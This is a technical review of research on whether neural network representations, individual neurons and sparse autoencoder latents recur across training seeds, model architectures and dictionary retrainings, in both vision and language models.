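Kapoor and colleagues compared pairs of image classifiers trained on the same task from different seeds. They used four standard networks, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19, and trained them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then repeated the work on CIFAR-100. A convolutional filter produces a value at every position of the image. Matching all positions would have taken too much computing, so they used only the value at the centre. A randomly chosen position gave the same trends.

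On all three measures, agreement was highest in the earliest layers and fell gradually with depth. This held for all four architectures and both data sets, and also between networks of different architectures. Linear regression, which allows stretching as well as rotation, scored only slightly higher than Procrustes, so most of the difference between two copies is a rotation.

Kapoor and colleagues say that agreement in deeper layers is still above 0.5, but they do not name the measure. It cannot be the permutation score, which falls to between 0.20 and 0.29 in its lowest layer, depending on the network, so it must be one or both of the more permissive measures. In the deep layers, then, the overall shape of the representation recurs fairly well, but individual neurons recur poorly.

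After training, deep layers agree less across seeds than early layers do, but much more of their agreement comes from learning. The mean Procrustes score was 145 percent higher in trained networks than in untrained ones in the first half of the layers, and 494 percent higher in the deeper half. Since no score can exceed 1, the untrained mean must have been below 0.41 in the first half and below 0.17 in the deeper half. Training hardly changed the agreement in the very first layers, and sometimes slightly reduced it, because even an untrained early layer computes something close to a linear function of the image.

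#### Whether the neurons themselves recur

To test whether the copies share their axes, meaning the directions that belong to single neurons, Kapoor and colleagues applied a random rotation to one copy's activations and calculated the permutation score again. If any set of axes were as good as any other, the rotation would make no difference. These are the scores for the ImageNet networks:

| Network | Original axes, lowest to highest layer | After rotation, lowest to highest layer | How far the original exceeds the rotated score |
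|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 | 10 to 202% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 3 to 181% |
| VGG-16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 22 to 81% |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 42 to 90% |

The rotation lowered the score in every network, so the copies share some of their axes. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-100, where the rotated score was slightly higher in at least one layer of ResNet-50. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the axes recur because these networks set negative activations to zero. A rotation can usually keep all activations non-negative only if it just reorders the neurons. This explanation resembles Yamins and Nayebi's argument about creases.

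Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, use a smoother function in place of this sharp cut-off. Kapoor and colleagues found that agreement between vision transformers trained from different seeds also fell with depth, but rotating their representations did not change the permutation score. The networks therefore had similar representations without sharing axes.

Other evidence gives less support to the idea that neurons recur across seeds, even in convolutional networks. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) matched neurons between small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and found that two trained networks matched worse than two with random weights, except at the narrowest widths. By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues found that untrained networks scored lower than trained ones on every measure. The two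 groups used different networks and scored the matches differently, and Brown and colleagues averaged over all layers, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

Brown and colleagues also rotated a layer's activations inside a trained network, froze that layer and retrained the layers after it. The network did not recover its accuracy, and it lost more accuracy when they rotated later layers. Each network therefore depends on its own axes, although a network trained from another seed may do just as well with different ones.

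#### When the agreement appears

Nearly all of the agreement that Kapoor and colleagues measured appeared within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), long before accuracy stopped improving. They conclude that most of the agreement comes from the shared images, the architecture and the early course of learning, and little from the solution the networks eventually reach. This counts against the idea behind Yamins and Nayebi's theory, that networks become alike because a hard task has few solutions.

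The timing alone is weak evidence, since a network learns a good deal about the task in one pass through ImageNet and Kapoor and colleagues did not determine when within the epoch the copies converged. They also acknowledge that their measures may miss subtle later changes. Better evidence comes from two ResNet-50 networks that they trained without labels. Although these networks never learned to name the objects, their agreement also appeared in the first epoch and fell with depth.

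#### Unfamiliar images

Kapoor and colleagues then tested the networks, without further training, on 17 sets of altered or unusual images. These included sketches, silhouettes, photographs with inverted colours or added noise, and objects with the texture of something else. The early layers of two copies agreed about as well on these images as on ordinary photographs. The deeper layers agreed less, and they agreed least on the sets where the networks recognised the fewest objects. In the early layers, agreement was almost unrelated to accuracy.

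This matters for explanations because researchers usually establish what a feature means on familiar data. A direction that corresponds to "dog" in a deep layer of one network may have a good match in another network for photographs but not for sketches. Switching from photographs to sketches would probably affect the match much less for an edge detector in an early layer.

### What depth leaves out

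Similarity falls consistently with depth across Kapoor and colleagues' networks, but this could have causes other than abstractness. An early layer is only a few steps from the pixels, which are identical for both copies. Each later layer works on the output of the layers before it, so it carries forward their differences and adds its own.

An experiment by Brown and colleagues shows that deep layers inherit a substantial part of their disagreement from the early layers, where the features are low-level. They trained one network, copied its early blocks of layers into a second network, froze them and trained the remaining layers from new random weights. Sharing only two blocks made the neurons of the two networks match significantly better.

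A score for a whole layer also averages over everything the layer represents. Kornblith and colleagues compared the last hidden layers of two CIFAR-10 networks, each with 64 neurons, and found that they shared about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. The object's class is the most abstract thing such a network computes, so here the abstract content recurred and much of the rest did not. A deep layer can therefore score low even when its abstract features are quite stable, as long as it also contains a lot of variation that the task does not constrain.

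Kapoor and colleagues' results on unfamiliar images fit this reading, because the deep layers agreed best on the images the networks could still recognise. But division by class is an easy case, since the labels impose the same division on every network. Nothing comparable determines how a network divides medical writing, or whether it represents deception as one feature or several.

#### The choice of measure

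In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) note that common similarity measures disagree even on whether networks from different seeds are similar. They tested whether each measure counts copies that differ only in their seed as similar, and counts a representation as different once it has lost important information. Their main examples were copies of the language model BERT, with 12 layers of 768 neurons each.

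One variant of SVCCA's underlying method measured a greater distance between layer 7 of one copy and layer 7 of the other than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same copy. CKA did well on this test but barely detected lost information. Ding and colleagues deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those along which the activations vary least. They had to delete 97 percent of them before CKA showed a bigger difference than the one between two seeds. By then, the accuracy of a probe that predicts whether a film review is favourable had dropped from 80 to 63 percent, where guessing gives 50. With Procrustes, the difference exceeded the one between seeds after they had deleted about 85 percent of the directions, when the probe's accuracy was 70 percent.

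The formulas show why. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the singular values of YᵀX, which measure how strongly the two copies vary together along successive pairs of directions. CKA's numerator is

s₁² + s₂² + …

while the squared Procrustes distance is

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …)

The squaring in CKA gives the largest directions far more weight than the rest. In a simple example, two copies have two neurons each. One neuron is the same in both copies and varies ten times as much as the other, which is unrelated between them. CKA is 10,000 / 10,001, or 0.9999, even though half of the neurons have nothing in common. After scaling both tables to length 1, the squared Procrustes distance is 0.02. That is small on a scale from 0 to 2, but 200 times the 0.0001 by which CKA falls short of 1.

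An abstract feature that is rarely active, such as one for deception, may account for very little of a layer's variation, so it could differ completely between two copies of a network without noticeably lowering CKA. High similarity scores for a layer are therefore poor evidence that any particular feature recurs. The downward trend in image classifiers is better supported, since it appears with all three of Kapoor and colleagues' measures, but its steepness depends on the measure.

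#### Layout and geometry in the brain

People's brains can differ in where activity occurs yet represent similar information. In *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy*, Petre, Lindquist and Wager (2026) compared brain scans of 414 people. For each region they measured layout (where in the region activity occurs) and representational geometry (how much the activity patterns within one person differ from each other). In higher-order cortex, layouts varied widely between people but geometry converged. Differences in layout were associated with differences in geometry only where anatomy strongly constrains the circuits, as in the sensory and motor areas. In data from 394 twins, geometry was also less heritable than layout. Kapoor and colleagues found a different trend among only four people, who had all viewed the same 1,000 photographs. Agreement between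 them fell from the first visual area to the higher ones on every measure, including Procrustes, which compares geometry. The two studies covered different regions and tasks, so their results do not directly conflict, but neither supports a general rule that abstract representations vary more between brains.

### Language models trained from several seeds

Most of this evidence comes from vision, and the decline in agreement at deeper layers is much less clear in language models. Kapoor and colleagues compared Pythia-160M models trained from different seeds on a standard set of sentences and report that agreement stayed high across the layers. Procrustes again gave scores nearly as high as linear regression, and the permutation score was lower. Agreement peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens of training, then levelled off or declined slightly, although the models kept improving up to 300 billion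 tokens.

The architecture may be part of the reason. Each transformer layer adds to the activations it receives rather than replacing them, which may keep the deep layers closer to the shared input. This cannot be the whole explanation, because vision transformers have the same design and their agreement across seeds did fall with depth.

*Logic Before Language* (2026) trained language models from three seeds and measured the similarity (CKA) between every pair of layers within each model. The patterns of similarity were almost the same across seeds, with a correlation above 0.99. So if layers 3 and 4 are very similar in one model, they are in the others too. But comparisons within each model can't show whether layer 3 of one model resembles layer 3 of another.

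#### Testing abstract properties directly

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, came closer to varying abstractness itself. They trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, so that each size had ten runs with different starting weights and a different order of data. They then trained probes for seven properties of text. Some were grammatical, such as a word's part of speech, and others depended on meaning, such as the sentiment or the topic of a passage. Each probe could draw on all layers at once, with weights that it learned.

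Copies of the same model trained from different seeds carried similar amounts of information about grammar and acquired it at about the same stage of training. The same was true of information about meaning. This suggests that topic and sentiment are about as reliably present as parts of speech. But van der Wal and colleagues trained new probes for each run, so the result does not show that the information lies along matching directions or in matching neurons.

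Although the runs encoded similar information, they agreed only moderately on multiple-choice questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs were clear outliers in accuracy, and only these two had sudden jumps in their training loss.

#### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

Comparing individual neurons is a stricter test. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium on 100 million tokens. For every neuron in one copy, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other copies and averaged these correlations. They then subtracted the same average computed after randomly rotating the other copies' layers, and counted a neuron as universal if the difference was greater than 0.5. About 1.3 percent of the neurons in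 GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) and about 4 percent of those in GPT-2 small passed.

So about 95 percent or more of the neurons did not recur by this standard, whatever they responded to. The rare exceptions usually had a clear meaning. Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of them into families:

- The most common type responds to one word or part of a word and occurs mainly in the first two layers.
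- Some respond to the previous token, for instance if it contains a comma, most often in layers 4 to 6.
- Neurons for grammatical features such as negation and plurals occur throughout the network.
- A large number respond to a topic or context, such as medical text, places in Japan or any language other than English.

Topic neurons are abstract in the relevant sense because they depend on meaning and context. Some of them recur as single neurons in networks trained from different seeds, without any rotation or other adjustment, so accidents of training probably don't always decide how a network divides abstract content.

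Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training and found that the share of universal neurons grew from 4.7 to 5.7 percent between 100,000 and 300,000 steps, most noticeably in the deeper layers. Neurons that became universal usually stayed universal. In the last two layers, more than 90 percent of them remained universal from one checkpoint to the next. That share was also fairly high in the earliest layers and was lowest around layers 2 to 5.

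This pattern is not a steady decline with depth, but it concerns how long a match lasts during training, not how many neurons match at each depth. The last layers are also ambiguous, because the universal neurons there are deep but often do something close to spelling. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all universal neurons in the later layers raise or lower the scores of particular sets of next tokens, such as years or words that start with a space.

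The families also don't show whether abstract neurons recur less often than low-level ones. Word neurons may be the most common universal type because they match more reliably, or because GPT-2 has more of them. Distinguishing these explanations would require also classifying the neurons that don't recur, many of which don't respond to any single thing that anyone could name.

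## Comparing different models

Features that recur across networks differing only in their random seed might still be missing from networks with a different architecture or training data. Comparing models of different sizes and designs is a harder test of whether features recur. Comparing a language model with an image model also comes close to isolating abstract content. The language model receives tokens and the image model receives pixels, so they share no low-level input, and whatever their representations have in common should concern what the texts and pictures are about.

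### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the broadest claim of this kind in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argued that as networks become more capable, their representations approach a single statistical model of reality, whatever the architecture, training objective or type of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which people see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, texts and images are the shadows, and a good enough model recovers the reality that produced them.

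One comparison of an image model with a language model used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, it found the ten other pictures with the closest activations in the image model, and the ten other captions whose activations in the language model were closest to those of the picture's own caption. The score is the average share of those ten captions that belong to the ten pictures. With 1,024 picture-caption pairs, two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

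Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with image models. More detailed captions also increased this overlap. Among 78 image models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. But the highest score between language and vision models was 0.16, meaning they shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or real disagreement.

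They also describe an experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined the first layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another through a learned linear map. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones, which agrees with the comparisons across seeds.

Their theoretical argument assumes a world of separate events and modalities that each record every event without loss. Consider models that learn to distinguish observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. At the optimum, the dot product of the representations of two observations a and b is

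f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur near each other. This depends only on the underlying events, so an image model and a language model end up with the same dot products.

The argument has two gaps for abstract features. First, real modalities lose information, and Huh and colleagues concede that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect models to agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information, which may exclude many of the most abstract concepts from any convergence between vision and language. Second, dot products determine a representation only up to rotation, so even if no information were lost, the argument would not determine which directions carry the features.

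### Correcting the scores for model size

Larger models can look more alike for two reasons unrelated to what they represent, according to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026).

The first is *width*, the number of values in each activation. CKA, the similarity measure based on dot products, adds up squared quantities, so chance correlations accumulate instead of cancelling. For two unrelated representations, the CKA score grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the width and n the number of examples. This ratio reached 8 in the comparisons of vision and language. Width doesn't affect the chance level of the neighbour score, which depends only on the number of neighbours and examples.

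Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer models allow 2,304. Because the scores are noisy, the best one tends to be higher when there are more comparisons.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how well the same two models match when the pairing of pictures and captions is random:

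1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and record the highest score, T.
2. Shuffle the captions, using the same shuffle for every layer, and record the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 200.
4. Sort all 201 scores, including the real one, and take the one 95 percent of the way up (the 191st) as the threshold τ.
5. If T exceeds τ, the calibrated score is (T − τ) / (1 − τ). Otherwise it is 0.

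Shuffling destroys only the correspondence between pictures and captions, leaving the models' width and depth unchanged. Suppose two small models have a raw score of 0.44 and a threshold of 0.30, while two large models have a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. Both calibrated scores are 0.20, so the large models' apparent advantage is an artefact.

The researchers applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes, which compares representations after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other. Exact distances did not agree even between close neighbours. The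 researchers acknowledge that calibration can show a lack of evidence for global convergence but cannot prove its absence.

### Neighbours, distances and categories

CKA depends on numerical similarities across the whole data set, while the neighbour score covers only close items and ignores how close they are. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two differences in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*. For each model, they linked all 1,024 items into a minimum spanning tree, the set of 1,023 links that connects every item with the smallest total length. They then counted the links that two models' trees had in common. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size. They conclude that models converge on relations across the whole data set as well as on local ones.

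The tree is a weak test of this conclusion because it always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Each link can connect at most two items to their nearest neighbours, so these links make up at least half of the tree. This may be why the tree and neighbour scores correlate at 0.968 across the model pairs. You et al. note that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

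Their test of distances is more informative. They gave each shared link the weight

exp(−|log a − log b| / τ)

where a and b are its rescaled lengths in the two models, and τ (here a tolerance, not a threshold) sets how closely they must agree. If the lengths differ by 10 percent, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01. At these three settings, the neighbour score kept 85.6, 39.2 and 5.8 percent of its original value, and the tree score fell by similar amounts. A stricter requirement has to lower the scores. But it also flattened the trend, so that more capable models no longer agreed much better than less capable ones.

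Even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that it falls sharply on larger data sets unless the number of neighbours grows in proportion. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are about 1 percent of the data. In a collection of a million pictures, 1 percent is 10,000, and two models could agree on much of that group without agreeing on which pictures are closest. They also found that the tendency for agreement to rise with language ability levels off for recent models.

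*Dogs aren't Cars*, which describes winning entries to a 2026 challenge on comparing representations, makes a related point about CKA. The measure mixes agreement on categories with agreement on single items, and the categories dominate when the pictures span many of them. The image models with the highest CKA were those with the lowest capacity, which may have represented little beyond the categories. When the pictures showed only dog breeds, the models' disagreement became visible. The distinction between dogs and cars is more abstract than the differences between two photographs of terriers, so in this case the models agreed more on the abstract content, though any competent classifier needs that content.

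*Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* (2026) compares small transformers with two kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one item at a time, on five artificial tasks. CKA between architectures was moderate even when all the models performed near chance, so the structure of the data may be enough to produce it. On a task with nested brackets, an index of agreement was 0.90 between the two kinds of recurrent network but only 0.55 to 0.68 between them and the transformers. The transformers were also worse at the tasks overall, so some of this gap may reflect ability rather than architecture.

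### Neurons that recur across models

All these scores describe whole representations. Researchers first compared neurons to find out whether individual features recur across models. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) matched neurons across a range of image models, keeping a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five closest matches. The neurons that recurred included some for low-level features, such as edges, and some for abstract ones, such as faces.

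Gurnee and colleagues found that a few percent of neurons, both low-level and abstract, recur across language models that differ only in their random seed. By the same standard, one would expect fewer matches between models that also differ in other ways.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used a looser standard to compare language models from four families, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Two neurons count as a match if each has its highest correlation with the other, however high that is. The number of matches R grew with the number of neurons N as

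R = c × N^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the matching *share* falls by 60 percent. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

In larger Pythia models, the matching neurons fired more often on code and mathematics, relative to how common these are in the data, and less often on ordinary prose and conversation. One matching neuron distinguished JavaScript from other programming languages almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 out of 1. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no counterpart in the other model scored 0.09, barely better than random selection would.

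Dravid and colleagues explain these results by competition for a limited number of neurons. The features that help prediction most get mostly dedicated neurons, which match across models. Other features share neurons in mixtures that differ from model to model. As networks grow, rarer features get dedicated neurons too, but the number of features that share neurons grows faster. On this account, whether a feature recurs as a neuron depends on how useful it is for prediction, not on how abstract it is. A feature for JavaScript helps predict a lot of training text, but one for deception may help with much less, in which case it would recur as a single neuron only in very large models, if at all.

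*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla, 2025) matches each neuron in one model to several neurons in another, spread over several layers. Between Llama and Qwen models, the activations predicted from these matches had correlations of 0.38 to 0.56 with the real ones. Early layers mostly matched early layers, and deep layers matched deep ones. However, assigning the layers at random lowered the correlations only slightly, from 0.558 to 0.510 for one pair of models and from 0.383 to 0.374 for another. Most of the agreement therefore does not depend on matching features of the same depth, so it is little evidence of whether abstract features recur across models.

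### Latents matched after training

SAE latents are easier to interpret than most neurons. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same text through two language models and paired each latent of one SAE with the latent of the other whose activations correlated with it most. They then discarded three kinds of pair:

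- those that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding
- those with no word in common among their five strongest tokens
- those in which several latents had the same partner.

Usually about 20 percent of the pairs were left. For two Llama models it was 7 percent.

Lan and colleagues next tested whether the remaining latents with related directions in one model also have related directions in the other. The SVCCA score between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired latents. Comparing the distances between latents instead gave a score of only 0.195, though this was still far above chance.

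The middle layers matched best. Early and late layers scored lower, and layer 0 did no better than chance. This differs from image classifiers, where the earliest layers agree most across seeds. But it is weak evidence that low-level features fail to recur in language models, because the filter removes punctuation latents, which are among the most low-level, and the test measures how latents are arranged more than whether they recur.

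Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents with related meanings. The table gives the SVCCA scores for two pairs of models, with the average for shuffled pairings in brackets.

| Group of latents | Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
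| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |

Every semantic group scored significantly above its shuffled average, except countries in the Gemma models. A latent belongs to "emotions" if its strongest tokens include words such as "rage", so it could qualify by detecting a single word rather than a meaning. The result shows that latents for related words have similar arrangements in different models, but not that features of wide context, such as a hesitant tone, also appear in different models.

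### One dictionary for several models

Another approach is to train a single dictionary on several models at once. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does this for four language models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one set of latents. In about half of the training steps, the method scales the four encoders' outputs to the same size and sums them, and the 128 latents with the highest totals fire in every model. In the other steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four. Each decoder must then reconstruct its own model's activation, both from that model's latent strengths and from those of the other models.

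The shared dictionary explained 96.6 percent as much of the variation in activations as separate SAEs did. When each of the four models selected its 128 latents independently, they had an average of 59 in common. A typical latent's activation strengths in two models had a correlation of 0.785, 1.8 times the correlation for separate SAEs matched after training.

The easiest shared latents to find activate often and are tied to particular words. To look for abstract ones, Ognev and colleagues took 13 families of concepts from earlier research and tested each with pairs of matching texts. A latent had to respond to the concept in all four models, and its strongest activations on new text had to fit that concept. Most candidates failed, some because they responded to a related topic instead. One that passed responded to evaluative language in two languages. The dictionary therefore contains some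 abstract features that all four models share, but because the search covered only selected concepts, it cannot show what proportion of abstract features are shared.

The latents' effects were less similar between models than their activations were. Scores for each latent's influence on the output had an average correlation of 0.48, so the same latent may play a partly different role in each model.

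#### Sharing by construction

Part of this agreement comes from the training method. When the models select latents together, the same latents fire in all four by definition. Each decoder must also work with the other models' latent strengths, so training pushes every latent towards one meaning. Where several sets of directions describe the activations equally well, separate SAEs could learn different sets, but a joint dictionary has to divide every model's activations in the same way. Its success shows that a common division is possible, but not that this division fits any model's activations better than others would.

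This effect can be large enough to reverse which of two methods has the higher correlations across models. Ognev and colleagues tested SPARC, an earlier joint method, for comparison with SharedSAE. SPARC's latents had higher correlations than SharedSAE's when the models selected latents together, but lower correlations when each model selected alone.

Adding a new model to a finished dictionary is a better test. Ognev and colleagues left out each of four models in turn, trained the dictionary on the other three and froze it. They then trained only an encoder and a decoder for the missing model. This pair reached, on average, about 98 percent of the reconstruction quality of a dedicated SAE. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that first translates every model's activations into a common space. An SAE trained on four models left 13.2 to 14.5 percent of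 the variation in their activations unexplained, and only 10.6 percent for an unseen fifth model.

So a joint dictionary captures more than the peculiarities of the models it was trained on. But in SharedSAE, the new model's encoder is trained partly to match the latents that the original models select. This shows that the new model contains the information those latents describe, but an SAE trained on the new model alone might divide that information differently.

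### From shared relations to shared features

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by which criteria for agreement they meet, instead of asking whether their representations are the same. Agreement on near neighbours is one of the less demanding criteria and has the best evidence across vision and language. It is much weaker than sharing a list of features, since two models could agree on which texts most resemble a given medical report even if their dictionaries divided medical writing in quite different ways.

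## Retraining the sparse autoencoder on the same network

Two SAEs trained on the same network can divide the same information differently. To measure how often this happens, researchers retrain the SAE with a different random seed while keeping the network, text and settings fixed. A large share of latents do not recur, but in GPT-2, where the evidence is most detailed, the missing ones mostly capture surface patterns rather than abstract features.

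### Matching the latents of two dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so a comparison has to begin by deciding which latent in one dictionary corresponds to which in the other. Suppose that two SAEs have three latents each, with these decoder cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

One-to-one matching gives every latent exactly one partner and makes the total cosine as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every one. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.95. Researchers usually count a latent as recurring if the cosine is at least 0.7, so only A1 recurs. A simpler rule matches each latent to its closest counterpart, even if another latent has the same match. Under that rule A2 recurs too, because its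 cosine with B1 is 0.75. The choice of rule matters little in real dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both, the two sets of matched latents overlapped by about 98 percent.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so this is far closer than chance, but it is a loose standard for calling two directions the same. Even the two features in the earlier example, where a plane was turned by 45 degrees, would just meet it.

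Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter test. They matched latents once by decoder direction and once by encoder row, which determines the activations on which a latent fires. A latent is *shared* if both matchings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. EleutherAI, their research group, explained in an earlier post that this threshold excludes more than 99 percent of the latents for which the two matchings disagree.

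With many retrained SAEs, each latent can have a score of its own. Gerasimov and colleagues call it the reappearance probability and estimate it as

p = (number of other SAEs that contain a match) / (number of other SAEs)

If A1 has a match in all 20 other SAEs, A2 in 13 and A3 in one, their scores are 1, 0.65 and 0.05. The researchers call a latent stable if its score is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. A1 is therefore stable, A3 is unstable and A2 is neither.

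### How much of a dictionary recurs

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of a multi-layer perceptron in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs received the same text in the same order, but they shared only 42 percent of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 percent. Most latents either had a close counterpart in the other SAE or were matched with a nearly unrelated one.

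Training with more seeds recovered some of the missing latents, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would level off above zero. The overlap between two seeds was smaller when the dictionary was larger or more latents could fire at once. Longer training increased the overlap, but probably only up to a limit. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training on GPT-2 to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents settled at about 8 percent.

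An SAE can reconstruct activations well with too little training data for its latents to be stable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead of the seed and compared each SAE with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 28.9 percent of its latents met Paulo and Belrose's standard for a shared latent, and with 5 million tokens only 2.2 percent did. In a different SAE design, one latent from a 5-million-token run was labeled as representing medical topics, while its partner in the reference was labeled as representing mathematical expressions and code. The latents for comparative words such as "more" matched almost exactly. These are only illustrations, but they show that a latent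 with an abstract label can fail to recur while a grammatical one recurs.

Paulo and Belrose found that latents without a counterpart were harder to describe on average, but some had accurate labels, so they are not all noise. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it would fire. The latent it was matched with in the other SAE had a label about characters inside longer words. A single SAE can therefore miss features with a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing activations rather than a complete list of the features that the model uses.

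### What kinds of latent recur

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 to find out *which* latents recur. Latents reappeared with an average probability of about 0.75; 52.2 percent were stable and 9.8 percent were unstable. Paulo and Belrose found that a much larger share, 35 percent, appeared in only one of nine SAEs, but their test also required the encoder rows to match, and they used a different network and a dictionary twice as large.

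Gerasimov and colleagues then had a language model label the latents. They kept the labels that predicted firing with an accuracy above 0.7 and counted how often certain words occurred in them:

| Word in the label | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| "letter" | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 6.0% |

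Labels for unstable latents typically describe spelling, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. Labels for stable latents more often describe grammar or meaning, such as reflexive pronouns, technical terms for servers, and characters' roles in stories. After seeing 100 examples marked as stable or unstable, GPT-5 sorted 100 labels into the two groups with 88 percent accuracy from the text of the labels alone.

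However, most latents for spelling are still stable, because the table draws on 6,547 labels for stable latents and only 1,020 for unstable ones. The word "substring" occurs in about 740 stable labels and 397 unstable ones. For "phrase", the numbers are about 2,095 and 42. Surface patterns have a higher risk of not recurring, but many of them recur in almost every run.

The stable latents are also abstract only compared with word fragments. A latent for the phrase "so as to" depends on more than a few letters, but it is far less abstract than a latent for a false statement or a hidden goal. The labels show that GPT-2's grammatical and topical latents recur more often than its spelling latents, but not how stable more abstract latents are.

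Unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed a random group of stable latents from the SAE's output, and separately a group of unstable latents four times as large, because unstable latents are less active. Removing the unstable latents hardly changed the accuracy of the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. Removing the stable ones did much more damage. These results are averages over ordinary text, though, so a latent that matters only in rare situations would also have little effect on them.

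When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents was far lower than in the trained network across a wide range of cosine thresholds. So the stability of latents in the trained network depends on what the network has learned, not just on using the same SAE recipe and text.

### Stability and depth

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison at several depths. These figures are for dictionaries of 16,384 latents. They come from a separate comparison, so the figures for layer 7 of GPT-2 differ somewhat from those above.

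| Network | Layers | Unstable latents, by layer | Stable latents, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4, 7, 10 | 21.9%, 8.0%, 3.1% | 33.9%, 44.7%, 48.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7, 12, 18 | 4.2%, 1.3%, 0.5% | 65.3%, 56.3%, 68.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 4, 7, 10 | 13.6%, 6.2%, 6.4% | 42.1%, 51.3%, 46.1% |

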